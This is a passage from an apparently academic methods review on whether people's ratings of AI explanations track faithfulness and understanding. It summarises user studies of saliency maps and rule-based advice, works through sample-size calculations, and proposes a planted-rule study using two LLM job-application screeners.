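Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that the original method mixes real relationships with measurement error and has no significance tests. They instead use a statistical model that estimates each property from several items and then tests the conditions formally. They demonstrate it on data from 18,047 people, and studies of explanations rarely have even a tenth as many, so most researchers in this field will have to compare the raw correlations and report the uncertainty in them.

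### Studies that collected ratings and other measures

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, used questionnaires, tasks and computed metrics to evaluate three kinds of heatmap for explaining a program that classifies photographs. Grad-CAM colours broad areas of the image, LIME cuts out whole sections, and Guided Backpropagation mostly picks out edges. Each of the 166 participants, nearly all graduates in information technology, saw only one kind. For each of 12 categories of photograph, they studied three examples with heatmaps, estimated how often the program was right about that category, and judged which of six other photographs it would classify correctly. Then they filled in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and rated their trust.

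| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error when estimating the program's accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Computed metrics on which it did best | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

Ratings of satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the kinds of explanation, so they gave no reason to choose one. People did the tasks best with Grad-CAM, but they did significantly better with it than with Guided Backpropagation only on the accuracy estimates. Choosing the kind that scored best on the most computed metrics would have meant choosing Guided Backpropagation.

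However, Grad-CAM had the highest satisfaction ratings and LIME the lowest, which is also their order on both tasks. The gap between those two is roughly 0.2 standard deviations for satisfaction and 0.6 for the accuracy estimates. Ratings may have been less sensitive to the difference between the methods, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference in ratings. Kares and colleagues calculated that 174 people would be enough to find a small to medium effect (f = 0.175, where f compares the spread of the group averages with the spread within groups). The standard calculation for three groups gives about 320 people for the same effect.

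The computed metrics also conflict with each other. Three of the seven concern faithfulness. Grad-CAM did best on one of these, which adds the highest-ranked pixels to a blurred image, while Guided Backpropagation did best on another, which removes them from the original. The number of metrics on which a method does best therefore depends on which metrics the researchers include. Kares and colleagues also tested whether the metrics predicted how well people estimated the program's accuracy. The results were mixed, and several associations were the opposite of what was expected. But each metric varied across only 12 categories, which is very little data for estimating an association.

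Ratings and performance agreed much better in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2023). The researchers blacked out most of 60 photographs of objects, rooms and landscapes, leaving 5% of each visible. They chose the visible 5% in four ways. Two relied on earlier participants, who had either looked at the important areas or outlined them. The other two were the heatmap methods Grad-CAM and XRAI. People read a label, such as "lighthouse", and decided as fast as they could whether the visible part matched it. Afterwards, 32 of them rated from 1 to 10 how well each part depicted its category. The table gives the error rate in the harder of two versions of the task, followed by the average rating.

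| What decided the visible 5% | Objects | Rooms | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where people looked | 4.0% / 9.4 | 6.2% / 7.0 | 12.9% / 7.2 |
| What people outlined | 4.2% / 9.7 | 9.0% / 6.8 | 10.4% / 7.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% / 6.7 | 6.0% / 7.2 | 15.0% / 7.0 |
| XRAI | 7.5% / 8.6 | 16.2% / 4.5 | 19.4% / 5.7 |

Across these 12 pairs, errors and ratings correlate at −0.79. On both measures, Grad-CAM was worse than XRAI for objects and better for rooms. The ratings separated the methods more consistently than the errors did, so a rating can be the more sensitive measure.

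Rating worked here because the raters could see the property they were rating. Anyone can tell whether a fragment shows the top of a lighthouse or a patch of wall. The raters had also just tried to classify the same fragments, so they knew which ones were hard. A recruiter who rates the faithfulness of the explanation "too little experience" has neither advantage.

The ratings were a worse guide to what the image-classifying model could use. Müller and colleagues gave it the same fragments, and for objects its five best guesses included the right answer 80% of the time with the outlined areas but only 35% with the areas people had looked at. People had rated both above 9. For rooms, the model failed with every 5% fragment. When the researchers enlarged the fragments, it did best with XRAI's, although people had given XRAI's small fragments of rooms the lowest rating in the table. (Nobody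 rated the larger fragments, so this last comparison is indirect.)

Two measures can also agree about groups but not about individuals. In *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), 45 people imagined that they were diabetic and took advice from a fictional program on whether to inject more or less insulin than usual. The program followed six known rules, such as advising a lower dose before drinking more than one unit of alcohol. One group saw if-then rules as explanations, another saw similar past cases, and a third saw no explanations. Participants then predicted the program's advice in 30 new situations, named the deciding factor each time, and rated their understanding.

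People who had seen rules named the deciding factor more often than people without explanations and felt that they understood the program better, but they did not predict its advice significantly better. Across individuals, felt understanding correlated at −0.007 with correct predictions and at 0.19 with correctly named factors. These correlations support the ratings' validity less than the group difference in naming factors does. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that how well people thought they understood the program differed from what the tests measured. Because the sample was small, the 95% interval around the 0.19 runs from about −0.11 to 0.46, so the ratings could still be moderately useful.

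### How many people a study needs

Researchers can work out in advance how many people they need. The usual target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of a given size if it exists. For a correlation r and a two-sided test at the 5% level,

n ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84)/z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a correlation of 0.2, z is 0.203 and n is about 194. For 0.4, z is 0.424 and n is about 47. The insulin study could therefore reliably detect only correlations of about 0.4 or more.

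Researchers should choose a sample size based on the correlation they expect to observe, which will be smaller than the true correlation if the measures are unreliable. If the rating has a reliability of 0.9 and the prediction test has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 shrinks to about 0.27, which takes a little over 100 people to detect instead of 47. Each person counts once toward the sample size, however many predictions they make.

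Showing that ratings are unrelated to understanding also takes a large sample. If a study of 194 people finds a correlation of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.14 to 0.14, which rules out a correlation of 0.2 but not one of 0.1.

### A study design for LLM explanations

To test whether people's ratings of an LLM's explanations are valid, researchers could train two copies of an open-weight LLM to screen job applications. Model E is trained to reject anyone with under three years of experience, and model R is trained to reject anyone with fewer than two referees. Training does not guarantee that a model follows its rule, so the researchers would change each factor separately, run every application many times, and keep only the applications on which the models behave as intended.

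Both rules are sensible, so neither explanation will look absurd, and participants cannot use common sense to tell which rule is in use. The insulin study was weaker on this point. Participants who saw no explanations still named the deciding factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and van der Waa and colleagues suspect that the advice was too intuitive.

An LLM then writes one set of explanations that cites experience and another that cites referees, and the researchers edit them to the same length and style. They assign each participant at random to one model and one set of texts. The experience texts are faithful to model E and unfaithful to model R, and the reverse is true of the referee texts. Across both models, the people with faithful texts and the people with unfaithful texts read the same words, so length, fluency and plausibility cannot explain any difference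 between the two groups. A further group reads placebic texts of the same length, such as "this application did not meet the standard required", as a baseline for the ratings.

Each participant goes through five stages:

1. She reads eight decisions with explanations. Every applicant either satisfies both rules or breaks both, so the two models make the same decisions.
2. She rates the explanations for clarity, plausibility and faithfulness, and rates her own understanding of the model.
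3. She predicts the model's decisions on 24 new applications without explanations. For the last 12, the software shows her the model's decision after each prediction.
4. She gives the same ratings again.
5. She reads the rule that the model really follows and rates the explanations' faithfulness one last time.

Most studies collect ratings like these early ones. At that point, participants with faithful and unfaithful texts have seen the same material, so, as derived earlier, their average ratings can differ only by chance. A large difference would suggest a mistake in how the researchers ran the study. It is more useful to compare each person's early rating of her understanding with her first 12 predictions, which she makes before getting any feedback.

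The two rules conflict in half of the 24 applications, such as one from someone with five years of experience and one referee. The researchers score these applications separately because they show which rule a participant has in mind. They also calculate the correlation between ratings and predictions separately for each group. Participants who trust an unfaithful explanation will get the conflicting cases wrong however well they think they understand the model, so a correlation across all participants would depend on how many received one. The researchers leave explanations out of the test because they would give away the decisions.

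Feedback on their predictions gives participants a fair chance to notice an unfaithful explanation. For example, a participant who has read that the model rejects people for lack of experience will see it reject someone with five years of experience. If people then lower their ratings of faithfulness, the later ratings reflect evidence that they didn't have when they gave the early ones. Making predictions without feedback would probably not be enough, since participants in the study by Chromik and colleagues hardly changed their ratings until they saw their results.

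The researchers have to show participants the model's rule last because it would reveal the answers to the prediction test. Showing the rule checks whether participants understand the faithfulness question as intended. Once they know the rule, they should rate the unfaithful texts low for faithfulness. If they don't, they have probably rated how well the text argues for the decision, and the researchers can't interpret the earlier faithfulness ratings either. Showing the rule also corrects any false ideas participants have formed about how the model works.

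To detect a correlation of 0.2 in each of the three groups, the researchers need 3 × 194, or 582, people.

### Where published guidance conflicts

Van der Waa and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they want to measure and diagram the effects they expect, choose a task and participants that suit the purpose, and combine self-reports with measures of behaviour. The Dagstuhl report also favours combining the two. The advice on other points conflicts or does not suit a study of this kind.

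Stumpf and colleagues say that researchers should check an explanation's faithfulness before showing it to users. That is good advice for choosing an explanation to put into a product. But a study of whether ratings are valid must also include unfaithful explanations, to test whether people rate them lower. Researchers still need to check faithfulness first, so that they know which explanations are faithful.

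The Dagstuhl report also recommends assessing people's understanding before and after they see explanations. Van der Waa and colleagues prefer participants not to know what a study is about, because people who concentrate on the explanations may behave differently from ordinary users. An initial test would reveal the study's purpose. The design above avoids that test by comparing randomly assigned groups, but its early ratings could have a similar effect. The researchers could let a random fifth of the participants skip those ratings and check whether their predictions differ from those of the other participants.

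Researchers also disagree about whether to average answers across questions. Van der Waa and colleagues averaged eight items on understanding so that the result would depend less on the wording of any one. Stumpf and colleagues recommend analysing individual questions instead of totals, because questions vary in difficulty and people show different patterns on them. Researchers can do both if they decide beforehand which is the main result. The average is better for a correlation, since single items are less reliable. The separate results could show, for example, that people predict well except where the rules conflict.

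Van der Waa and colleagues recommend a controlled setting where possible and call the quality of online results ambiguous. According to the Dagstuhl report, an online study is sufficient for a study of hiring software. A design that needs 582 people practically has to be online, with attention checks to remove careless participants.

Two of the Dagstuhl report's example studies have flaws that its general advice should have prevented. The hiring study lists actual understanding as a measure, but participants only look at different interfaces and fill in a questionnaire. In the other study, nurses choose which patient gets an intensive care bed. This design is much better because the nurses decide both before and after seeing the AI's recommendation, and the researchers report results separately for right and wrong recommendations. But in an optional test, the nurses predict the AI's ranking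 of patients while looking at the explanation of that ranking, which could give the answer away.

### Costs, and the objection that planted rules are unrealistic

Kares and colleagues paid each participant £6 for a session of about 28 minutes. At that rate, 582 people would cost £3,492 before the recruitment platform's fees. Van der Waa and colleagues paid €20 each plus travel, so the same number of people would cost at least €11,640. Researchers would also have to train and check two models and write the texts. With 47 people per group, the online version would cost £846 but would probably not detect a correlation well below 0.4. A team that only wants to know which of two explanations people prefer doesn't need to spend this much.

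A more serious objection is that real models don't follow one-sentence rules. An LLM's answer may depend on many features, vary between runs, and have causes that no short text could describe. Van der Waa and colleagues accept that using a fictional, rule-based program limits what they can conclude about real systems. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* notes more generally that controlled studies with simplified, fictional tasks are often methodologically sound but far removed from real use.

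The planted-rule study shows whether people can detect unfaithfulness from a model's behaviour. The simple rule makes this easier, so people who cannot tell that an explanation is unfaithful after watching the model contradict it several times are unlikely to do better with a model whose behaviour is harder to follow. However, the study does not measure how closely ratings correlate with faithfulness in the explanations that a particular LLM produces, because matching the texts removes every visible difference between faithful and unfaithful explanations. In practice, unfaithful explanations might often be vaguer or contain contradictions, and ratings could then correlate with faithfulness.

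To measure how well ratings track the faithfulness of an LLM's own explanations, researchers would have to collect explanations of its answers, score each one for faithfulness by changing the input, as Matton and colleagues did, and have people rate them. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 takes about 194 explanations, however many people rate each one. With six altered versions of each question plus the original, each run 50 times, that would require 67,900 responses from the LLM. The faithfulness scores would be less certain than a planted rule, and the correlation would hold only for similar questions, readers and models. A developer who then trained the LLM to get higher ratings would have to measure the correlation again.
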